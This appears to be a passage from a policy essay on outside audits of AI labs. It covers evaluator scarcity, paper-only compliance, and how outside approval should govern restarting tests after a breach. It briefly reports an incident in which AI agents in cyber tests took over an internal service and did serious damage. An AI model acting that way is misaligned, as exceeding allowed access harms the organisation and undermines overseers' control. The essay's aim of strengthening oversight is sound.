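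The shortage of outside evaluators is a bigger problem than their competence. Assigning them at random works only if several groups could do the job, and today the same few organizations review most of the leading labs. These organizations need the labs' goodwill, and some of their staff will eventually want to work for the labs. A common fund could pay to train more evaluators, but that would take years, and the companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of the month.

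### Will audits reward paperwork?

Outside checks often change a company's paperwork without changing its practice, as *Audit Masquerade* found and Ontario's checklist reports suggest. SB 53 could have the same effect. For example, OpenAI could answer the Midas Project's complaint by adding a page of risk tiers to each system card. That would take an afternoon, and it wouldn't make any model safer unless the tiers changed what the company did.

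Gujarat's reform worked better because the technical agency went back to the plant and measured the pollution again. An AI auditor could do something similar by running an unannounced drill of OpenAI's 30-minute rule, or by trying to reach the internet from an environment the company describes as sealed. These checks would quickly expose a control that exists only on paper. The accord doesn't require them, so the company and its auditor could spend the same money on reading policies instead.

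### Will they slow the response?

Outside oversight slows the response to an emergency if staff have to wait for an outsider's permission. In July, OpenAI's agents did serious damage within hours of an alert, and no outside body could have met in time to prevent it. The people on duty need the authority to stop a test themselves.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, so a 30-day pre-release government review that started with that announcement would have delayed the launch by three days. Companies can avoid most of the delay from such reviews by giving evaluators access to earlier versions while still working on the safeguards.

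Outside approval would be most useful before a restart. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7 without understanding why agents had been able to take over an internal service. Keeping the tests off for another week while an outsider asked why would not have been dangerous. A rule could let anyone on call stop a test but require an outsider's agreement to restart it after a serious breach. That would delay only the restart, where waiting does the least harm. The company would still press for a quick answer, and the outsider might give in, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it bargained over its own deadline at Davis-Besse, but the company would at least have to justify the restart to someone who wasn't working toward its launch date.
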